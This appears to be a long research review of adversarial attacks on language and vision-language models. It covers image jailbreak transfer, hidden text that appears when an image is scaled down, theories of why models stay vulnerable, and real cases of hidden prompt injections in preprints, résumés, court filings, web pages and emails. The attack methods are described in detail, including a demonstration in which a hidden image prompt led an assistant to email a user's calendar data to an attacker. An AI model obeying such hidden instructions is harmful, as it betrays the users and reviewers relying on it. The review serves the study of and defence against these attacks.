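The 2023 attacks relied on the model's gradients, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not make available. An attacker can instead prepare an image on open models, called surrogates, and send it to the closed one. Bailey and colleagues tested this approach using only open models. One image produced the exact sentence in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, the two models they had prepared it on, but never on a third model, BLIP-2.

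Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images that jailbreak one model also jailbreak others, using more than 40 open models. Every image jailbroke the model they had prepared it on, but almost none had any effect on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image prepared on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as a single model, but failed on the rest.

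An image prepared on one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that had started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image prepared on one raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of the same model gradually removed the effect. An image prepared on eight models closely related to the target transferred strongly in most cases, but an outsider seldom has access to that many close relatives of a commercial model.

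Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the failures may occur because so many images can jailbreak any given model that the search quickly finds one suited to that model's peculiarities. Adding seven more models to the search hardly reduces the number of images that would work.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, using two imaginary networks. The first turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x) and computes the score w·φ(x). The second uses a rotated version of the same representation, with its weights rotated to match, so the two give identical scores for every input. Any change to x therefore affects both scores equally. However, a change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first score by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), where Q is a rotation. If the rotation is random, the best attack on the first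 network is as likely to lower the second score as to raise it. The average size of its effect on the second score is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images act like changes to a representation, because a projector converts them before they reach the language model, and each model's projector does this differently. No two of the models they compared had similar embeddings after this step. When they skipped the projector and optimised the converted embeddings directly, the jailbreaks did transfer. Text suffixes, which reach every model as ordinary tokens, also transferred, although their success rate on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. The argument is plausible for models with a separate projector, but Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process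 images and text together from the start, and real networks differ by more than a rotation.

### Transfer to commercial models

Attacks that make a model describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker, transfer far better than attacks that make it obey. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* repeated that attack on models from 2026 and compared it with an improved version, using 100 pairs of pictures and pixel changes limited to 16/255 for both.

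| Model | 2025 attack | 2026 attack | 2026 attack, every keyword matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |

For the first two columns of results, a language model judged whether the description fits the chosen picture. The last column uses a stricter test, in which the description must contain every keyword that people assigned to that picture. The attack therefore conveys the general subject more reliably than the details. Adding two more surrogates raised the success rates to 73%, 75% and 99%.

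Newer models are not consistently more resistant. The 2025 attack was much weaker on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-4o, but Claude models seem to have become less resistant. A version of the attack that succeeded in 85% of cases on GPT-4o succeeded in only 17% on Claude 3.5. Reasoning about a picture does not reliably help either. OpenAI's o3 detected suspicious marks in some images but still described the picture the attacker intended, and the attack succeeded in 98% of cases.

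Small open models differ from one another just as much. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make models mistake pictures for randomly chosen others. It succeeded in about 2% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision at every pixel limit, but in more than 45% on Granite-Vision at the larger limits. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose targets included GPT-5.4, notes that direct transfer to commercial models is less effective without several surrogate models.

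These results are consistent with the failures to transfer jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues distinguish between changing the content of an image and hiding instructions in it. To change the content from a dog to a cat, for example, an attacker pushes the image's embedding towards that of a real cat picture. Vision encoders trained on similar pictures and captions probably respond to many of the same faint patterns, known as non-robust features, so a change that works on several encoders may work on another. The target's own projector then processes the result as it would a real cat picture. A jailbreak image resembles no real picture, so its effect depends on how a particular projector and language model respond to unfamiliar inputs.

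A false description can still cause harm, for instance when an assistant compares products or screens uploaded pictures. But the attacks reached high transfer rates with a limit of 16/255, and people often notice changes of that size. At 4/255, every transfer attack in the 2026 comparison was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Images can also jailbreak commercial models through visible content, such as a flowchart that contains the harmful request. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran fixed sets of image-and-text jailbreaks, many of them of this visible kind, on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 strongly resisted the attack that worked best on almost all other models, but were particularly vulnerable to another. People can see these attacks, so their success is weak evidence about small pixel changes.

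### Text that appears only when the image shrinks

Image scaling attacks work without gradients or a surrogate model. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and an attacker can arrange the pixels so that readable text appears only in the smaller version. The user sees nothing suspicious in the full-size picture, but the model processes the hidden text as it would any other text in an image.

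Shrinking a picture can reveal text because it discards information. If a program reduces a picture from 4,096 to 1,024 pixels in each direction by keeping every fourth pixel, the small picture depends entirely on about 6% of the original pixels. A person looking at the full-size picture mostly sees the other 94%. More refined methods combine several neighbouring pixels, but they often give some much more weight than others, so a few pixels still disproportionately influence the result. Engineers call the resulting false patterns aliasing. Aliasing also makes fine stripes on a shirt look like broad waves on television.

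*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the attack on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. In the command-line tool, a harmless-looking picture led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The setup allowed the model to use connected services without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstrations don't show how reliably the attack works.

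The attacker has to know how the system shrinks pictures, because text prepared for one method may not appear with another. But the attack doesn't depend on a weakness in the model's calculations. Once the picture has shrunk, the revealed text is an ordinary prompt injection, so a model that resists every small pixel change could still follow it.

This also makes the attack easier to expose than a hijack image, since anyone who looks at the small version can read the message. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, or show users exactly what the model receives. It advises against relying on a supposedly safer shrinking method, because less common methods can be attacked too. It most strongly recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

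## Explanations of why models stay vulnerable

Researchers have studied small, misleading changes to inputs for more than a decade and still disagree about why these changes work. Some explanations concern what a network learns from its training data, or how it stores what it has learned. Others concern how developers teach a language model to refuse requests, or how its input mixes instructions with other text. Most are compatible, because they account for different steps between a changed input and a changed answer.

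### Faint patterns that predict the right answer

A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the right label, even one that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain many patterns useful for prediction but so faint that a small change can reverse them. They call these non-robust features.

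In the simplest case, each picture x has a label y, either +1 or −1, and a feature f turns the picture into a number. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so it tends to point to the correct label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every picture. Suppose the average for a faint fur texture is 0.3, and the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 in each picture. The average falls to −0.2, so the texture now tends to point to the wrong label, although the animal looks the same.

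If this explanation is right, a classifier should be able to learn from the faint patterns alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an existing classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might contain faint cat patterns and be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

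When they picked the wrong labels at random, the new classifier was right in 63.3% of cases, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They also tried choosing the wrong labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The new classifier then scored 43.7%, whereas one that had learned the visible shapes would have called every dog a cat and scored close to zero.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the altered pictures also contain faint traces of robust features. These traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment. The objection is weaker when labels follow a fixed rule, because the visible content then consistently points to the wrong class.

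Ilyas and colleagues also used their explanation to predict when an attack prepared on one network would work on another. Among five network designs, attacks transferred more often to those that had learned more from the mislabelled pictures. This fits the idea that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same faint patterns.

Some attacks use no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built changes to pictures that fooled one classifier in 98.6% of cases but a newly trained copy in only 0.8%. Ordinary attacks of the same size fooled the copy in 52.1% of cases. A classifier trained on Nakkiran's altered pictures reached 2.5% accuracy on normal ones, so the changes contained almost nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran calls such weaknesses bugs, meaning blind spots of one network.

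Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with some labels deliberately wrong. A simple rule would still separate the two kinds if every pixel changed by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. After the network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every picture. The data contained no fragile pattern, and the vulnerability came from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that non-robust features are one reason attacks work, and accept that there can be others.

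Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common bugs are. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and counted an attack as a bug if the altered picture barely changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starts. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks at a limit of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Non-robust features therefore explain most attacks at the larger limits, but not at 1/255, where people are least likely to notice the change.

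### Features that share dimensions

Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses lists of 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, which forces many features to use directions that overlap slightly.

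Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has activity aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads the strength of feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from other features, and it usually stays small because an ordinary input activates few features at once. But suppose 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, which could be as much as a real cat would raise it. Small effects add up in the linear argument about pixels too, but superposition also predicts which combinations will work.

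In toy networks from 2022, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, meaning that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When features were active more rarely, the networks stored more of them in the same space and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, in which a network trains partly on inputs altered to mislead it, reduced both the vulnerability and the superposition.

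Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because they could not control its superposition. They compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's numbers into separate features. The autoencoder reconstructed these numbers more accurately for the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as would be expected if the attacks exploit interference.

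Stevinson and colleagues built toy classifiers in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The attacks they found by search closely matched these calculations. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Separately trained classifiers shared vulnerabilities only if their features were arranged similarly. Attacks transferred in 5% of cases when the inputs were uncorrelated, and in 98% when correlations in the data had forced the classifiers into nearly the same arrangement.

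The same researchers then tested larger image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. When the last layer compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate on unaltered images. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but it may matter less when a network has plenty of dimensions.

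Ilyas and colleagues locate the fragility largely in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how a network represents it. In a useful test of this disagreement, Crawford and colleagues used a method from Ilyas and colleagues to build training pictures that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier, then trained a new classifier on them in the normal way.

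| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Normal, on "robust" pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The figures are the shares of pictures classified correctly. Training on the "robust" pictures helped at 3/255, so the data matter. But at 8/255 the protection was gone, and most successful attacks relied on non-robust features that the new classifier had learned from the "robust" pictures. How a network processes a pattern evidently matters too, as the superposition account predicts.

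### A much larger set of "cats"

Another explanation is that networks may put far more inputs in a category than people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. If the network's set of cat pictures is far larger than a person's, almost any picture will be close to one that the network classifies as a cat.

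They estimated the size of the sets by counting the directions in which their pictures vary. One of their measures is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class score about 10. The pictures that a standard classifier accepts as that class score about 3,060, although a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values. CLIP, the source of many vision encoders, gave an even larger gap, with more than 135,000 for the pictures it matched to a description and about 20 for real photographs. A meaningless string of letters gave the same result as a real description.

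In a simple geometric model, the distance from a random picture to a set depends on how many dimensions the set has. If colour values range from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random CIFAR-sized pictures is 3,072/6 = 512. The squared distance from a random picture to a set with few dimensions is almost as large, at about 500, but it falls to about 50 if the set extends in every direction.

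The explanation predicts that more robust networks have smaller sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. The most robust one, which classified 71% of pictures correctly under attack at 8/255, still scored far above real photographs. For a few of its classes, random members of the set looked recognisably like horses, dogs or deer, but in most other cases they looked like noise.

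The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. The samples also began as random noise that was changed until the network classified it confidently, so some of the measured variety comes from the noise itself. Even so, the main claim is supported by how little the noise had to change before the network classified it as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues only suggest that the same holds for language, but with invisible characters the mismatch is exact. There are 256^800, or about 10^1,926, possible suffixes of 800 variation selectors, and a question looks the same with any of them. A tokenizer that removed the selectors would make all these inputs identical, but most tokenizers keep the inputs distinct. The mismatch explains why an attacker has so many inputs to choose from, but not why some of them change the model's answer.

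### Tokens rarely seen in training

One possible reason language models stay vulnerable is that some tokens hardly ever occurred in their training data. Training normally adjusts a token's input embedding only when that token appears in the text. If it never appears, the embedding stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero. A token can be missing from the training data because developers often build the tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model.

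Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in dozens of open models. They used the embeddings to select the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then asked the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even in prompts that made repetition the obvious answer. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that data.

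Under-trained tokens can cause garbled or invented answers, so they might explain why invisible characters reduce a model's accuracy. In UTF-8, 240 of the 256 variation selectors begin with a byte that ordinary text almost never needs. However, Land and Bartolo left tokens for incomplete characters out of their repetition test, and most selectors turn into such tokens. Some invisible characters do appear in training data. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R model contains fragments of the English flag emoji, which includes invisible tag characters. Land and Bartolo traced these fragments to a program that had converted flag images on Wikipedia pages into emoji.

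Rarity also can't explain why the choice and order of characters matter. Gao and colleagues found that random suffixes seldom jailbroke a model, even though they consisted of the same rare characters as the tuned ones. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, inserting the common letter "A" could do more damage than inserting a selector. Under-trained tokens may make a model less reliable, but they don't explain how an attacker steers it towards a particular answer.

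### Refusals that depend on the first words

Safety training may be easy for an attacker to bypass. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Once the model has begun to comply, it behaves much like a model without safety training.

They tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B without safety training, using 330 harmful requests. On its own, Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they made its answers begin with a short refusal such as "I cannot", the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. A model can therefore appear safe even if training has taught it little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

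To find out whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of each model along the same harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained versions give to the next token w. Suppose there are only two options, to refuse or to comply. If the trained version refuses with a probability of 99% and the untrained one with 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 52% and 50%, it is below 0.001. In the experiment, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. When the researchers fixed more and more of a harmful answer's opening, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

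Training favours this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

The explanation fits the invisible suffixes of Gao and colleagues, who tuned them only to produce a compliant first word. It applies equally to images, because every answer has a beginning, whatever the input. But it doesn't explain how a suffix or a picture changes the first word, or why a model describes an altered picture falsely when there is no refusal to overcome.

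Later research suggests that models can still recognize harm at points in an answer where they no longer refuse. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signals that a text is harmful become clearer as a harmful answer continues. These signals appear mainly when developers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, and are much weaker at the answer's own tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that changing the order of training can help models refuse later in an answer. Its method suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and made three models more resistant to harmful openings. An invisible suffix could be harder to stop, since it remains in the input and can influence every token of the answer.

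### Instructions and data in one sequence

Conventional secure software keeps commands separate from data so that, for example, a customer's name can't become a database command. A language model receives both as tokens in one sequence. Developers can add role labels, separators and warnings, but these are more text for the model to interpret, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that none of them is a hard boundary.

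Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, developed a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. None of the models they tested did so reliably. Better prompts and fine-tuning either brought little improvement or made the models less useful. Newer models resist prompt injection better, as the Gray Swan tests of Claude Opus 5 showed, but this resistance is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

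*ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving each token two embeddings, one for instructions and a rotated copy for data. The word "delete" then has a different embedding in a user's request than in a web page. Developers can add this to an existing model with further training. The method depends on software correctly labeling text as instructions or data, and it offers little protection against jailbreaks, which come from the user and therefore count as instructions.

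The missing boundary between instructions and data explains why a hidden message can work even if the model processes everything correctly. A model may accurately decode tag characters, or read text revealed by shrinking an image, and then obey that text when it should treat it as data.

### Which explanations fit together

Superposition, the mismatch between human and machine categories, and shallow safety training could each apply to both text and images. The evidence that superposition makes models vulnerable to attacks comes mainly from toy networks and image classifiers, although language models also store more features than they have dimensions. The missing boundary between instructions and data also matters for images that contain text. Under-trained tokens are a problem only for text, because pixels reach the model without a fixed vocabulary.

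The non-robust features explanation fits images well but invisible characters poorly. A pattern must occur in the training data to be useful for prediction, and long runs of variation selectors almost never do. The explanation also helps explain why image attacks transfer unevenly between models. Attacks that cause false descriptions often transfer, as expected if models learn the same faint patterns, but jailbreaks rarely do and look more like the adversarial examples Nakkiran calls bugs.

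Several causes may combine in one attack. With a tuned invisible suffix, unfamiliar tokens could produce unusual activity inside the model, interference could turn that activity into a higher chance of beginning the answer with "Sure", and shallow safety training would let the harmful answer continue. This sequence is plausible, but only the last step has direct evidence from language models. If it's correct, deeper safety training could prevent the jailbreak without making the model any better at reading text full of invisible characters.

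### Larger models, adversarial training and byte-level models

Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models cope better with words split into single characters. However, size alone did not protect models from inserted variation selectors. Larger models also do not reliably have fewer under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 such tokens in Llama 3 8B and 462 in Llama 3 70B, but 20 in Llama 2 7B and 32 in Llama 2 70B.

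A more capable model can be easier to attack with a hidden message, because a model must decode the message before it can obey it. Recent commercial models remain vulnerable to image attacks. The superposition explanation gives no reason to expect scale alone to solve the problem, because a larger model has more dimensions but can also learn more features to fill them.

Adversarial training has a stronger but limited effect. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about six percentage points. The average change needed to manipulate the classifier's features grew from about 3/255 to 13/255. Larger changes still worked, and at 32/255 accuracy was only 1.4%. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some loss of ability is unavoidable, because a network without superposition can store fewer features.

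Another training method, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for network weights that can be changed slightly with little harm. Crawford and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the share of bugs among successful attacks but left non-robust features as easy to manipulate as before, so the two weaknesses evidently need different remedies. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255.

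Results from small image classifiers may not carry over to language models. For images, a limit on pixel changes defines one set of changes to train against, but text can be altered by many kinds of insertions, swaps and reorderings. Training on some of these may give little protection against others, as Khan and P found with their small model.

Byte-level models have no vocabulary of word pieces, so an inserted character can't make the tokenizer split a word differently. But the character still adds three or four bytes in the middle of the word, and the resulting byte sequence is just as rare in training. Byte-level models are also slower, and Land and Bartolo note that few developers had adopted them by 2024. In the *TokSuite* tests, converting decorative letters to plain ones before the model received them worked far better than reading bytes.

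## Hidden text in use outside the laboratory

Job applicants, researchers and litigants have hidden text in documents to influence the software that reads them. Where the method is known, they mostly used ordinary letters in white or a tiny font. Senders of phishing emails have used invisible characters on a much larger scale, but to get past email filters.

Website owners were already hiding white keywords on white pages 25 years ago to rank higher in search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. In March 2023, a researcher named Riedl showed that white text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot return false information. Murray's *PhantomLint* (2025) describes this as the first known warning about hidden prompts in documents.

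### Instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors from 14 institutions in eight countries had hidden instructions in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The authors hoped that reviewers would give the papers to a language model instead of reading them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the web for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline for the review to follow, including trivial weaknesses to mention. The authors had hidden the instructions with white text and microscopic fonts. The near-identical wording suggests that they copied from one another.

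Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but the search could find only familiar phrases in public documents. Conference submissions are usually confidential, and authors can delete the instructions before they post a paper, so Lin treats 18 as a lower bound.

One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin is unconvinced, because a neutral trap would not ask for praise. Murray did find a genuine trap in a preprint whose hidden text told an AI reviewer to write a story about Shrek and Donkey, which would expose the use of AI without helping the author. Teachers set similar traps in white text to catch students who paste assignments into a chatbot.

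Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers received a better review. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, however, hidden prompts had no effect when the user asked for critical comments.

### Hidden keywords in résumés

The most systematic count of hidden text comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, dated July 2019 to December 2025. The detector looked for text that a reader would probably miss, for instance because it was smaller than 4 points or almost the colour of the page. A language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden the text on purpose. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

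More than 90% of the résumés with hidden text contained no instructions. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained instructions to a model, such as a command to recommend the candidate.

Hidden keywords can also fool older software that only matches words, so the 1% only partly measures attacks on language models. In the dataset that covers the whole period, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, mostly before language models were common in hiring. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the decline.

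The detector makes errors in both directions, so the 1% may not be the conservative lower bound the researchers call it. Manual checks suggested that about 86% of its alarms were correct, which would reduce the count to about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%. To look for missed cases, the researchers inspected 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this detector and another had passed, and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the passed résumés, so the true share could be several times higher than 1%. The data do not include hiring decisions, so they can't be used to tell whether hidden text helped anyone get a job.

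### Court filings

On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion in a Connecticut court with tiny white text at its beginning and end. The text told any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's ruling, according to the court's decision, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026). *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper.

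When the judge ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, the plaintiff hid more text in his next filings, including jokes and a link to a video. He told the court that the original instructions were an "audit" to find out whether it used AI. On 6 August Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so he now has to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Bush and Gray say the ruling is apparently the first US sanction for a prompt injection aimed at a court.

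The hidden text did not affect any ruling, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. In passages quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026), Spader explains that the attempt itself was wrong and compares it to a private message to the court that the other side can't see or answer. In a single informal test described in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reporters gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it.

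Brazil has had more cases. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas punished two lawyers for an instruction in white text on a white background. The penalty was 10% of a claim worth about R$842,500, according to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* and Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026). The instruction was to produce a superficial defence that left the supporting documents unchallenged, which suggests that the lawyers were targeting their opponents' AI tools. Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* instead describes the court's own AI as the target, and reports that the court's system flagged the passage before the model processed it.

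Eight days later Brazil's Superior Court of Justice opened an inquiry, after lawyers reported 11 suspect cases to its judges that week, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that by November the court had scanned almost 6 million case documents. Its software flagged 116, and people confirmed hidden commands in 40 of them. That is about one document in 150,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate for hidden instructions in résumés. People checked only the flagged documents, so the count excludes any hidden commands the software missed. The country's Supreme Court considered its first such case in September, and two justices voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted the tactic, according to *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia,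 2026).

### Web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found prompt injections on 9,681 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code, metadata and the headers sent with a page. These can reach a model only if software passes this material on with the visible text. Other website owners hid instructions in the page itself, with 1,358 uses of reduced text size and 851 of page elements with no size at all. Some pages combined several tricks.

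Google scanned the same archive and found that many apparent attacks were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners. Search Engine Journal reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into an assistant's memory.

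### Invisible characters in phishing emails

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft discovered a very large use of invisible characters while searching for emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The search flagged messages containing invisible tag characters. Its first version also picked up the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain such characters. After the researchers excluded these, most remaining matches were harmless and came from email-security systems, mailbox providers or researchers' tests.

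The search matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Matches had also been low during the preceding week, so the return to work on Monday doesn't explain the increase. Volume later peaked at about 2.37 million messages a day and stayed high on weekdays until mid-May.

The researchers examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The senders had placed a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" in emails offering business loans. The recipient saw a normal word, but a filter searching for "funding" would not find it. A machine-learning filter might receive unfamiliar tokens instead of the usual one, as language models do when an invisible character splits a word.

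The 1.3 million is therefore a count of emails containing tag characters. Most of these emails were designed so that a person would read the message and a filter would misread it, not to make a language model follow an instruction. About 96% of the flagged volume came from finance-themed domains that Microsoft attributes to one campaign, so the figure doesn't represent 1.3 million separate attackers. It also doesn't measure how many emails got past Microsoft's defenses. Other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters.

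Phishers had split words this way long before. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes campaigns that broke up keywords with invisible Unicode characters, and Avanan had found zero-width characters in phishing links in 2018. The use of tag characters was new and came after AI-security researchers had publicized them.

### Demonstrations are not incidents

Security researchers have shown that other methods can work, but their tests don't measure how often attackers use them. Paz's web page with the altered font, for example, was an experiment rather than an attack on a real target. The Connecticut plaintiff did not use altered fonts, none of the 18 preprints contained them, and Zhang and colleagues do not list them among the hiding methods in their résumé study.

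The same distinction applies to the images Trail of Bits made, which reveal text when scaled down, and to a December 2025 test by the security company PromptArmor, which Mondaq describes. The researchers hid text in a document and asked the legal AI assistant Vincent to extract quotations from it. Vincent then displayed a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

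### How people hid the text

| Case | Number found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 18 manuscripts | White or tiny text |
| Connecticut lawsuit | 1 case, several filings | White and tiny text |
| Parauapebas labour case | 1 case | White text |
| Brazil's Superior Court of Justice | 40 documents | Not reported |
| Brazil's Supreme Court | 1 case | Not reported |
| Résumés | 2,030 flagged | Colour, size, position or layers |
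| Web pages | 9,681 pages | Mostly undisplayed parts of the page |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | 31 companies | Instructions in the button |
| Phishing emails | Over 1.3 million on 9 February 2026 | Invisible characters |

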